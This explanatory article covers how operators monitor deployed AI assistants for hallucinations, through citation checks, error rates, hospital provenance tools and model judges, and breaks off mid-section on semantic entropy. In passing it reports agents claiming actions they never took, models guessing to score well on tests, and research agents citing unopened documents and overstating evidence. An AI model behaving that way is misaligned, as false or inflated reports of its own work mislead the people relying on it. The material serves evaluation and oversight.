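# Monitoring AI systems in use for hallucinations: citation checks, sampled human review, user feedback and human approval

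## What counts as a hallucination in a system that people are using

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Businesses use such models to answer customers, summarise records and draft letters. The models sometimes hallucinate, which means they present as fact something that is false or has no basis in the documents they work from. Hallucinations are harder for an operator to catch in a system already in use than for a researcher to catch in testing beforehand, mainly because nobody has a list of right answers to the questions customers will ask.

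*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows how one such statement can cost a customer money. On November 11, 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline had no such rule, and the reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the refund within a week, and did not get it.

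Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers disagreed. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, and CTV News' *Air Canada chatbot decision a reminder of company liability* reported that it would comply. The airline never told the tribunal what kind of software the chatbot was, so the case is not evidence about language models in particular, but it is relevant to anyone who offers one to customers. An Air Canada representative conceded the "misleading words" in February 2023, after the customer, Moffatt, had emailed a screenshot. The decision does not mention any earlier check that had caught them.

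### False statements and unsupported ones

Operators are best served by a broad definition of hallucination that covers any statement presented as fact that is false or that the system's sources do not support. Researchers often treat these two cases separately. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), for example, distinguishes factuality hallucinations, which contradict world knowledge or cannot be verified, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the material the model received.

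The same answer can be a hallucination by one standard and correct by another. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that is given a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no address. Someone who works on summaries would call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on general knowledge questions would call it correct. Liu and colleagues conclude that the word has no definite meaning until the evaluator specifies a reference (what counts as true for the task), which part of it the model can see, and how to resolve conflicts between sources. Each claim in an answer is then true, false or unknown, and the answer contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false.

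Unknown claims do not count against the model in that scheme. The broad definition is stricter here, and for a business it probably has to be, because a customer cannot tell a lucky guess from a statement based on the contract.

Suppose an insurer's assistant answers 200,000 customer questions a month from the company's policy documents, and 2% of the answers, or 4,000 a month, contain a hallucination. A claim is one statement in an answer that a reader can check separately. A claim is supported if it follows from the passage cited or supplied for it, even if that passage is false. One customer asks how long they have to report water damage. The deadline is 30 days, but it was 60 before the policy's last revision.

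| | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "You have 30 days", with a citation to the current policy, which sets 30 days | "You have 30 days", with a citation to a paragraph about photographs that contains no deadline |
| **False** | "You have 60 days", with a citation to last year's policy, which set 60 days | "You have 90 days", with a citation to the current policy |

Only the top left answer is sound. The 60-day answer matches the model's source document, but that document was out of date. Comparing the answer with its source will never reveal this error, and the remedy is to clean up the document store. The true but unsupported answer does no harm today, but its 30-day figure came from outside the insurer's documents, perhaps from what is common among insurers. The model may well keep giving that figure after the insurer changes its deadline.

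If the store contains both versions of the policy, somebody also has to decide which one prevails. The insurer might choose the version in force on the date of the damage. Liu and colleagues concede that such rules can be subjective, but argue that every evaluation already contains one, usually unstated.

### Errors of other kinds

Hallucinations are only one kind of error, and *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering test, distinguishes them from other errors in its labelling rules. Three other kinds of failure need separate treatment in a live system.

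An omission leaves out something the customer needed. For example, the assistant might say that the policy covers burst pipes without mentioning the exclusion for homes that have stood empty for more than a month. Each claim may still follow from its passage, in which case a claim-by-claim check will pass the answer. According to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, a Yale School of Medicine study found that clinical notes drafted by AI often lacked important details, such as how long a symptom had lasted.

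Faulty reasoning is harder to separate from hallucination. Suppose the policy pays 80% of any repair cost above $500, so a customer with a $3,000 repair should get $2,000. An assistant that quotes the terms correctly but takes 80% of the whole bill and then subtracts $500 arrives at $1,900. That figure is a false claim, so it counts as a hallucination even though it came from a calculation error. But if the assistant gets every figure right and then advises the customer to file a claim for a $520 repair, which would pay $16, the advice is poor but contains nothing false. Liu and colleagues call this second kind of mistake, a bad choice based on a correct picture of the world, a planning error.

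Agents, which are models that act through other software, can also report actions they never took. If the insurer let its assistant file claims, the assistant might say it had filed one when it had not. There is no agreement on what to call this. Liu and colleagues count an agent that reports clicking a non-existent button as hallucinating, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, classes false reports of completed actions as deception. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) blurs the boundary further by including fabricated facts and citations under deception. It makes sense to count false reports of actions separately, because an operator has to check them against the log of the system's actions rather than a policy document.

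### Why models still hallucinate

*ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report by Губайловский, describes a Stanford study of how the known weaknesses of language models have changed over the years. The study found that the newest models hardly ever cite works that do not exist. Models still give wrong answers, however.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives two reasons for hallucinations. First, models learn patterns during training, which helps them with spelling but not with rare, arbitrary facts such as a stranger's birthday. Second, most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or "I don't know", so developers who aim for high scores end up with models that guess. On one test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right but only 26%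 wrong, because it declined to answer the rest.

That pattern is still visible in December 2026. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual recall with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. On the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the most accurate model is Claude Fable 5.2, with 79% correct and a net score of 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so the model answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly. Of the questions it did not get right, it answered more than half incorrectly instead of declining. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest such share, at 4%.

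An assistant that works from documents hallucinates less because it relies less on recall, but it can still misread a passage or miss a conflict between two passages.

Whether hallucination could ever disappear is a separate dispute. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) retells a mathematical proof that for any computable language model there is some set of questions and correct answers on which it must fail. OpenAI holds that hallucinations are not inevitable, since a model can always decline to answer. The two positions are compatible because the proof allows exactly one correct output for each input, so declining counts as a failure under the proof even though it tells nobody anything false. The proof changes little for the insurer, which needs to know how often its own assistant is wrong about water damage, not just that every model must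 fail on some questions.

### Why monitoring differs from testing

Production traffic, meaning the real requests and answers of a system in use, lacks the fixed questions, answer key and fixed model version of a test. To judge an answer about water damage, someone at an insurer has to find the right version of the policy and read it, then repeat this for the next answer. The questions shift towards roofs and fallen trees after a storm, and the legal department revises the policies. The model also changes, often without the insurer asking for it.

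That last change can happen quickly. OpenAI updated the default ChatGPT model, GPT-5.5 Instant, in May and again in June 2026, and in August it moved users to new models, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes. The model's name did not reliably identify the version, because the GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT was then a later version than the GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's coding tool. If an operator measured an error rate in May, the system it applied to was no longer in use by the autumn.

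Nor can the operator borrow a rate from the developer's tests. OpenAI picks many of its test questions because earlier models failed on them, and warns that the resulting rates do not reflect how common hallucinations are in production. Test and live results can also disagree about direction. In the August release, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on a simulated self-harm test, yet OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in its online experiments. (That was a test of safe behaviour, not of facts, but the difficulty is the same.)

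Small choices in the evaluation set-up also affect the reported rate. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that, on the day GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI changed the model's hallucination rate in the launch announcement from 4.2% to 2% within a few hours, and its predecessor's from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers gave its best estimate of the available models' performance, and the models themselves had presumably not improved in that time.

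### Rates and severity

There are two common measures of how often a system hallucinates. The claim-level rate is the share of claims that are hallucinated. The response-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one hallucinated claim. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* notes that the gap between the two can be large because most answers contain many claims.

If each claim is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, and an answer has *n* claims, then the answer is free of errors with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The response-level rate is therefore

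1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 1% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, about 9.6% of ten-claim answers will contain at least one wrong claim (1 − 0.99^10), as will about 18% of twenty-claim answers. The response-level rate, which is the share of answers with at least one wrong claim, can therefore rise just because a system's answers have become longer.

Errors in the same answer are often not independent, because a model that has misunderstood the question or received the wrong document will tend to make several. With a claim-level error rate of 1% and ten claims per answer, anywhere from 1% to 10% of answers could contain an error. The figure is 1% if all the wrong claims fall in answers that are wrong from start to finish, and 10% if no answer contains more than one wrong claim. The operator therefore has to measure the response-level rate directly.

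The insurer's 2% is the share of responses that contain at least one wrong claim. If each response made four independent claims, about 0.5% of claims would be wrong. A manager who saw only the 0.5% might think the assistant four times better than one who saw only the 2%.

Neither rate measures how serious the errors are. A wrong closing time for the claims office and a wrong statement about whether the policy covers a flood each count once. The insurer's service would therefore get worse while its rate improved if hallucinated answers fell from 4,000 a month to 3,000 but those that would cause a customer to lose their cover rose from 100 to 400. Severity needs its own scale. After deciding that a claim is hallucinated, a reviewer rates it by what would happen if the customer acted on it.

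Published hallucination rates often depend on how severe an error must be to count, and that threshold varies. OpenAI's 2025 GPT-5.2 card gives the share of responses with at least one major factual error, while the August 2026 card counts factual errors of any size, so the two figures are not comparable. The older convention of counting only major errors also explains why, in OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 12.7% of the o3 model's claims were incorrect but only 22.0% of its responses had a major error, far fewer than the formula for independent errors would give.

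### Three jobs for a monitoring system

An operator may monitor an assistant to measure how often it is wrong, to find out which answers were wrong, or to prevent wrong answers from doing harm. A method that works well for one of these purposes can be nearly useless for another.

An operator can estimate the hallucination rate from a modest number of answers if it chooses them by a known rule. If the insurer's staff reviewed 1,000 random answers, they would expect to find about 20 with a hallucination, which is enough for a rough estimate. About 3,980 other answers with hallucinations from the same month would remain undiscovered, and the customers who received them would still believe them.

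To find those individual answers, the insurer has to search all 200,000, which in practice requires software, or wait for customers to complain. Moffatt's complaint to Air Canada included a screenshot that proved one answer was bad, but it didn't show how many other travellers had received the same advice.

To prevent harm from a wrong answer, the check has to happen before the answer reaches the customer, or at least before anyone acts on it. A review the next morning may allow the insurer to write to the customer and correct the mistake, but by then the customer may have missed a deadline or paid a builder. The insurer's assistant produces more than 6,000 answers a day, far too many for a small team to read in advance, so the company would have to decide which few are serious enough to hold for human review.

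## Tracing each claim to the source cited for it

Many assistants attach citations to their answers, such as a link to a web page or the number of a policy section. When nobody has a list of right answers, a reviewer can check whether the cited passage supports what the assistant wrote, rather than work out from scratch whether the answer is right. An answer can pass this narrower check and still be wrong.

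### Checking an answer claim by claim

Suppose a customer tells the insurer's assistant that a pipe has burst and asks what happens next. The assistant replies: "Your policy covers burst pipes (section 4). It pays 80% of the repair cost (section 7) above the first $500 (section 8). You have 30 days to report the damage (section 9) and must send photographs of it (section 9). We will reply within five working days."

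The reviewer starts by splitting the answer into claims. There are five here, because the sentence about the deadline also contains a separate requirement to send photographs. Where to split is partly a matter of judgement. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, scored whole sentences because they found no clear definition of a claim. They held that every statement about the outside world needs a source, however obvious, and exempted only such things as questions to the user. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training AI research agents, also exempts transitions and summaries of claims already cited.

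The reviewer then rewrites any claim that doesn't make sense by itself. For example, "It pays 80%" is unclear without the sentence before it, so it becomes "The customer's home policy pays 80% of the cost of repairing a burst pipe above the first $500." The rewrite has to keep any conditions. If the assistant had added "provided you were living in the house" and the rewrite dropped those words, the reviewer would be checking a claim the assistant never made.

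Next the reviewer fetches the cited passage. This is easy in a company's own document store if the system recorded which version of the document the assistant was given. Web pages are harder to check because they may change, disappear or be behind paywalls. The reviewer also needs a rule for which claims a citation covers. Liu, Zhang and Liang applied a citation only to the sentence containing it. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it (*Cited but Not Verified*, 2026).

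The reviewer then decides whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does not address it. One test is whether a reasonable reader would accept the claim with "According to this passage" in front of it. The reviewer must judge from the passage alone. Even a reviewer who knows that the deadline is 30 days must record that section 9, which covers photographs, does not address it. The reviewer can then check the other passages the assistant received. If one of them gives the deadline, the assistant may only have misplaced a citation. If none does, the number came from somewhere else, which is a more serious problem for the insurer.

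Finally, the reviewer logs the claim, the passage and its version, and the verdict. If the insurer later finds that the assistant kept citing last year's policy, with its 60-day deadline, after the revision, the insurer can search the log for all answers that relied on the old paragraph and write to the customers who received them.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang defined two measures that summarise these verdicts. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany. A citation that supports only part of a claim counts towards precision if the claim's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. If *F* citations give full support, *P* give partial support of this kind, and the answer contains *N* citations, then

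citation precision = (*F* + *P*) / *N*.

| Claim | Cited passage | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The policy covers burst pipes | Section 4 | Full |
| It pays 80% of the repair cost above $500 | Sections 7 and 8 | Partial from each, full from both together |
| The customer has 30 days to report the damage | Section 9 | None |
| The customer must send photographs | Section 9 | Full |
| The insurer will reply within five working days | None | None |

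Three of the five claims have full support, so citation recall is 60%. Four of the five citations, counting section 9 twice, help support the claims they are attached to, so citation precision is 80%.

It is easy to raise either precision or recall at the expense of the other. If the assistant cited every section of the policy for every claim, recall could only go up, but precision would drop sharply because most of the citations would be useless. If it cited only section 4 for the first claim, precision would be 100% and recall 20%. Recall also depends on the rule for splitting an answer into claims. A reviewer who treats the 80% share and the $500 threshold as separate claims gets four supported claims out of six, or 67%, from the same answer. An insurer has to settle on one rule before comparing results from month to month.

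Published figures need the same care because researchers use the terms differently. The precision test in *DEEPRUBRIC* passes a citation if it supports some key points of the statement, a much weaker requirement than full support.

In early 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang applied their measures to four AI search engines: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. They put 1,450 queries to each and had 34 trained annotators judge the responses. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, with a range from 11.1% for YouChat to 68.7% for perplexity.ai. An average of 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. The products tested are now out of date, but the study is still a good guide to the time and money this checking takes. Annotators spent about four minutes on each answer with citations and earned $1 for it. At that pace, checking all 200,000 of the insurer's monthly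 answers would take more than 13,000 hours, or about 80 full-time reviewers.

### Whether the source exists, supports the claim, was used and is true

A reviewer can check four things about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, whether the model used it, and whether what it says is true. Passing one of these checks is little evidence that the citation would pass the others.

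The easiest thing to check is whether a source exists, and software can do most of this by opening the link. Invented sources were once common, and lawyers have filed court papers citing cases that don't exist. SourceCheckup is a program that generates medical questions, splits models' answers into statements and compares each statement with the sources given. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, described an early run that covered five models, 1,200 questions and more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. Four of the models invented a significant share of their web addresses. The fifth, which searched the web before answering, did not have this problem.

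*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on AI health misinformation, reports that in SourceCheckup's later results, valid links did not guarantee that answers were fully supported by the cited pages, even when the models could search.

Onweller and colleagues found the same gap in research agents, which search the web many times and write a report with citations. They tested 14 models on research questions drawn from a pool of 130. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the facts attributed to it in only 39% to 77% of cases. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic, so an operator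 who monitored only those two things would have missed the decline.

Other tests of research agents give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which the cited page supported the claim in 78% of cases for OpenAI's research agent and 94% for Claude with search. It also describes a test on 100 tasks taken from real use of the search service Perplexity, in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The models, tasks and scoring rules all differed. Part of the gap is probably because Onweller and colleagues applied one citation to several earlier sentences, any of which could then fail. Newer models have since replaced the leading ones in their test. They also tested only web search, so their percentages do not apply to an insurer's assistant that reads a fixed set of policies.

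Answers to news questions show how often sourcing fails in consumer AI products. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC published a study in which professional journalists judged such answers. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*, the study covered 2,709 responses from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages and 18 countries, and 45% had at least one significant issue. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated information, in a fifth of the answers.

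Sourcing was the more common failure. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports sourcing issues in 31% of responses overall, with 72% for Gemini and under 25% for each of the others. It also reports that, for questions about BBC news, the share of responses with significant issues fell from 51% in a study that February to 37% in the later one. These rates are per response, so they are not comparable with citation recall, and the assistants have changed a good deal since.

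Checking whether the model used the source it cites is much harder. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped cause the model to make it. Suppose a model knows from training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, writes that, and then cites a retrieved page that agrees. The citation is correct but unfaithful, and it looks exactly like a faithful one. Some systems look for supporting documents only after writing the whole answer. Their citations are unfaithful by design, because the documents could not have influenced the answer.

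Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model that writes its citations along with its answer does something similar. The model was Command R+, which is trained to answer from documents. They took short phrases that the model had cited, usually two to four word-pieces long, and pasted them without context into other documents. A model that relied on what the documents meant should ignore a stray "Emperor penguin" at the end of an unrelated page. Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the researchers had picked it at random, and in 57% when it was a relevant document that the model had not cited before. This shows that matching words can be enough to make the model cite a document. The 57% applies only to planted phrases in one model, although the paper's abstract presents it as the share of citations that lack faithfulness.

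More recently, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) examined records of what agents open in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. They found that GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the documents it cited (95 of 496), and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2% (34 of 1,458). For the rest, the agents relied on what the search results showed them, which for Luna was typically an extract of under 600 characters. An extract may well be enough to support a claim, but it may also stop just before a sentence that limits the claim.

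If the insurer's assistant gives the 30-day deadline from memory instead of from the policy it cites, it may keep giving that deadline after the policy changes, even if the citation looks good today. The insurer can test for this by changing the deadline in a copy of the policy and asking again. If the answer stays the same, the assistant was not relying on the policy.

Liu, Zhang and Liang state that they measure only whether a reader can verify a statement against its cited source, and that a verifiable statement may still be false.

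### From supported claims to a correct answer

It is tempting to reason that if every claim has a citation, and every citation supports its claim, the answer must be correct. That conclusion needs more premises than it seems to:

1. Each claim follows from the passage cited for it.
2. Each passage is true, in force and applicable to this customer.
3. No other passage limits or contradicts the ones cited.
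4. Where a claim draws on several passages, they support the whole claim together, and not just its parts.
5. The answer leaves out nothing that the customer needs in order to act.

A citation check tests the first premise, and a careful reviewer will also test the fourth. The others need different work.

A statement can match the source it cites and still be wrong because the source is outdated, as with the 60-day deadline from last year's policy. To catch this error, the system has to compare the cited version with the version that applies to the customer's claim.

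Selective quotation can make a claim wrong even when the cited passage supports it. For example, section 4 of a policy may support the statement "Your policy covers burst pipes", but the statement is wrong for a customer who falls under the exclusion for empty homes.

Singha Roy and colleagues studied a similar error, which they call smoothing: drawing a conclusion that has some support in the sources but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows. They tested seven research agents on four sets of questions. For each conclusion, one program searched the cited documents for supporting evidence and another searched for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A language model then scored the overstatement from 1 to 5, with 3 or more meaning that the claim was materially overstated. On every set of questions, at least 22% of each system's claims scored 3 or more. The share was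 about half for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These shares are rough, because one of the two human annotators agreed with only 62% of the model's scores of 3 or more in a sample.

To reduce overstatement, they also gave the agents the full text of the documents the agents had cited and told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of materially overstated claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Neither the documents nor the instructions alone reduced it nearly as much. This suggests that an insurer should give its assistant the exclusions along with the section on burst pipes, and tell it to use them.

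The fourth premise fails when an answer combines two supported statements into an unsupported third. Suppose one section of the policy covers the repair of burst pipes and another lets customers call any licensed plumber to stop a leak. The assistant cites both and writes that the policy covers repairs by any licensed plumber. A hurried reviewer will find repairs mentioned in one section and licensed plumbers in the other and accept the statement, although the policy may pay only for repairs by approved contractors. Singha Roy and colleagues found the same pattern in technical reports. One agent cited evidence that three techniques each made AI models faster in particular settings, and concluded that using all three would keep very large models fast, although none of the evidence covered the three together.

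Omissions are the most awkward case because leaving out an unsupported claim can raise citation recall. If the assistant dropped the unsupported deadline and reply time from its answer about the burst pipe, recall would rise from 60% to 100%, but the customer would no longer know there was a deadline. To find an omission, a reviewer has to start from the policy and ask what this customer needed to know. For common questions, the insurer could write a short list in advance (cover, exclusions, payment, deadline, evidence) and check answers against it. Automatic checks that start from the answer also miss omissions. HLTH (2026) notes that VeriFact, a program that compares AI-written medical text with the patient's record, cannot detect omissions and treats the record as true even where it is incomplete or wrong.

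### Two hospital systems that link statements to the record

Hospitals use this kind of tracing daily because a doctor who signs an AI-written summary needs to know where each statement came from.

Stanford's MedAgentBrief drafted the part of a discharge summary that recounts the patient's stay. It used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write from the physicians' notes and linked each statement to the note it came from. Every night it emailed new drafts to the 11 physicians of a 24-bed unit, who could use, edit or ignore them. The pilot ran from August 1 to October 11, 2025, and covered 384 discharges. Physicians used the AI's text in 219 of them (57%).

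Physicians gave detailed feedback on 100 summaries. Epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports that 25% had omissions, 20% had inaccuracies and 2% had made-up content. Many of the omissions were events that happened after the overnight draft or laboratory results stored outside the notes, so checking the summaries against the notes could not have revealed them. Physicians rated 88 of the summaries as having no potential for harm and one as likely to cause moderate harm. According to Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries*, that one recorded a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but left out that the patient had already completed a nine-day course and was taking the tablets for an unrelated reason. Independent reviewers later judged that it posed no risk.

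These percentages cover only the summaries the physicians chose to comment on. They gave feedback on 88 of the 219 summaries they used but only 12 of the 165 they didn't use. If they tended not to use the worse drafts, the true error rates were higher. The physicians reported no citation errors, even though they found inaccuracies in a fifth of the summaries. Perhaps the links led to the right notes but the drafts misstated what the notes said, or perhaps few physicians clicked them. The hospital switched MedAgentBrief off in April 2026, ahead of a similar tool from its records supplier.

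Duke University's hospitals built Scout, which answers staff questions by searching a patient's whole record. Each claim links to the original data, and an "evidence card" shows the relevant lines of written notes. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues had 20 clinicians and other staff complete ten realistic tasks each, five with Scout and five with the record system alone, in random order. They told participants to verify their work when using Scout.

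Tasks took about 6.0 minutes with Scout and 9.7 without it, a saving of 37.6%. Senior physicians who did not know which tool a participant had used scored the results from 0 to 10. Accuracy was no worse with Scout, within a half-point margin the researchers had set beforehand, and completeness was 0.84 points higher. Participants nevertheless rated their own performance slightly lower with Scout. Gao and colleagues suggest that people may trust their work more when they have found the information themselves.

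The Duke team also split Scout's outputs into claims and had a language model compare each one with the patient's chart. In five outputs that people then checked by hand, the model had passed 170 claims, all correctly, and flagged 17, of which 11 turned out to have support in the chart. Of the other six, two were true but lacked a proper citation. The rest included claims based on outdated notes that newer ones contradicted, the same kind of error as the 60-day deadline. The reviewers found no claim that was unrelated to anything in the chart. Five outputs is a very small sample, but it suggests that systems working from documents tend to misread them or repeat outdated facts more often than they invent claims.

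Even a small misreading can matter. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 sets of comments from 10 physicians on another summary tool. It describes a draft that changed the severity of a patient's heart valve narrowing from "moderate" to "severe". A link to the right note would have made that error easy to spot, but only if the physician opened it.

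### What links change for the reader

Links make claims easier to check by taking the reader straight to the evidence. In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026) tested a design in which clicking any sentence of a medical summary opens the source note at the matching line. The 46 clinicians who tried it on invented patient charts gave it an average usability score of 86 out of 100. Several said that ordinary citations, which name only the document, had left them scrolling through long notes.

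A link from that tool does not prove that the source note supports the summary. The software links each summary sentence to the sentence in the note with the closest meaning, as measured by a similarity score, and classes the pair as verified if the score is at least 0.70. But similar sentences can disagree. For example, "You have 30 days to report water damage" and "You have 60 days to report water damage" would probably score well above 0.70.

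There is less evidence on whether readers open the links. In the study by Parambath and colleagues, participants chose what to inspect and valued being able to check only the statements that seemed important or surprising. That is a sensible use of time, but it gives little protection against errors that look ordinary, such as an incorrect deadline of 60 days. The study measured how usable people found the design, and the Scout trial measured time, workload and quality. Neither was designed to count how many links people opened or how many errors they caught by doing so.

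In interviews for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, some doctors in the United States and the Netherlands said they looked at the references a model gave, and one preferred Perplexity because it shows its sources. They mostly described judging whether a source was reputable. That is worth doing, but a reputable source may still not support the claim, and the doctors said that seeing good references gave them a sense of security.

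Readers also can't rely on their impression of an answer to decide when to check its citations. Among the four search engines that Liu, Zhang and Liang tested, those whose answers people rated most helpful had the least accurate citations, with a correlation of −0.96. Four products are too few to establish a general rule, but the paper's explanation is plausible: engines that copied closely from web pages cited them accurately but often failed to answer the question, while engines that wrote more freely sounded more useful but departed further from their sources.

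The insurer can at least record how often its customers open a cited section. A click would not prove that the customer read or understood the section. But if only one customer in a hundred ever opens a citation, the insurer cannot count on customers to catch the assistant's mistakes.

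## Automatic checks that flag suspect answers

Checking one answer by hand takes minutes, so an insurer that wants to examine all 200,000 answers a month needs software. An automatic check gives each answer a score or a flag. Its sensitivity is the share of hallucinated answers it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound answers it does not flag.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose the insurer's check has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. Of the 4,000 hallucinated answers in a month, it flags 3,200 and misses 800. It also flags 5% of the 196,000 sound answers, or 9,800. Only about 25% of the 13,000 flagged answers contain a hallucination.

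The flags still help reviewers a lot. Reviewers find a hallucination in one out of 50 answers when they read at random, and in one out of four when they read flagged answers. But if the insurer automatically blocked every flagged answer, it would withhold three good answers for each bad one.

Test results usually look better than this because test sets contain far more hallucinations than live traffic does. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, built a set of 3,224 answers to questions about supplied documents, and people labelled 35% of them as hallucinated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as the check, flagged 82% of the hallucinated answers, and 60% of its flags were correct, which means it also flagged about 29% of the sound answers. With the same error rates on the insurer's traffic, it would flag about 61,000 answers a month, and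 only 5% of those flags would be correct. The real result would probably be better, since the researchers chose questions likely to produce hallucinations and better models have come out since.

The main kinds of check differ in what the operator must have access to and what they add to the cost of an answer.

| Check | Access needed | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|
| A second model judges the answer against the documents | The question, documents and answer | One or two model calls |
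| The same model answers again several times, and software measures disagreement | The ability to repeat the request | Typically five to ten more answers, plus the comparison |
| Software reads the probabilities the model gave its own words | A model service that returns these probabilities | Almost none |
| A probe reads the model's internal activations | The model itself, running on the operator's machines | Almost none after training, which needs labelled answers |

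### A second model as judge

*Detecting hallucinations with LLM-as-a-judge*, by Biswas and Vernier, describes a judge that Datadog, a monitoring company, built for its customers' live traffic. Datadog prompts the judge to list every point on which the answer and the documents disagree, quoting both. The judge labels each point as a contradiction or an unsupported claim, and can withdraw it if the two agree after all. Ordinary code then converts the list into a flag. If the insurer's assistant gave a 60-day deadline and the policy set a 30-day one, that would be a contradiction. A promise to reply within five working days, which appears nowhere in the policy, would be an unsupported claim. Operators can flag both kinds or only contradictions.

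How well a model detects hallucinations depends heavily on the wording of its prompt. On RAGTruth, a set of human-labelled answers, GPT-4o with Datadog's prompt found 83% of the hallucinations, and 79% of its flags were right. With another company's prompt, the same model found 68%, but 91% of its flags were right. These are a vendor's figures for an old model, but newer judges are sensitive to wording too.

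*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared seven automatic judges with human labels on 900 answers to general knowledge questions. The human annotators marked answers as hallucinated only if they contained something false. One prompt asked the judges to flag anything that a short reference answer did not support, and another asked them to flag only contradictions and false details. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 381 of the 499 sound answers with the first prompt and 76 with the second, but the number of hallucinated answers it missed rose from 4 to 47. Claude Opus 4.7's false alarms fell much less, from 84 to 54. Llama-3-8B, a small model, missed 260 of the 401 hallucinated answers with the second prompt.

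Most of GPT-5.4's false alarms came from following the stricter instruction, and an insurer may want that strictness. An insurer that counts every unsupported claim as a hallucination should say so in the prompt, then compare the judge's flags with labels its own staff gave a few hundred answers using the same rule.

Like other comparisons with the source, this check can miss omissions and errors that come from the documents themselves. It also works less well on long documents. Chen and colleagues' judge had an F1 score of 0.71 on documents under 1,000 characters and 0.62 on those over 5,000. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of hallucinations found with the share of flags that are right. A home insurance policy is much longer than 5,000 characters. The insurer could send the judge only the relevant sections, but it might leave out the exclusion that makes the answer wrong.

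Small models trained specifically to detect hallucinations are cheaper to run, but *RAGognizer* (2026) reports that detectors such as LettuceDetect perform strongly on the type of data they were trained on and worse on other data. Chen and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that scored 0.996 on a test whose hallucinations another model had deliberately written. It scored 0.66 on their own test set, where the hallucinations had arisen naturally, slightly below the untrained judge's 0.69. An insurer should therefore be wary of a product tested only on planted errors.

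### Asking again and measuring disagreement

A model that is guessing will often give a different answer if it gets the same question again. Software can exploit this even when there are no documents to compare the answer with. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues brought to wide attention in *Nature* in 2024, measures how much the answers differ in meaning. The software collects several answers, groups those that mean the same thing and calculates

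SE = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ,

where *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*.

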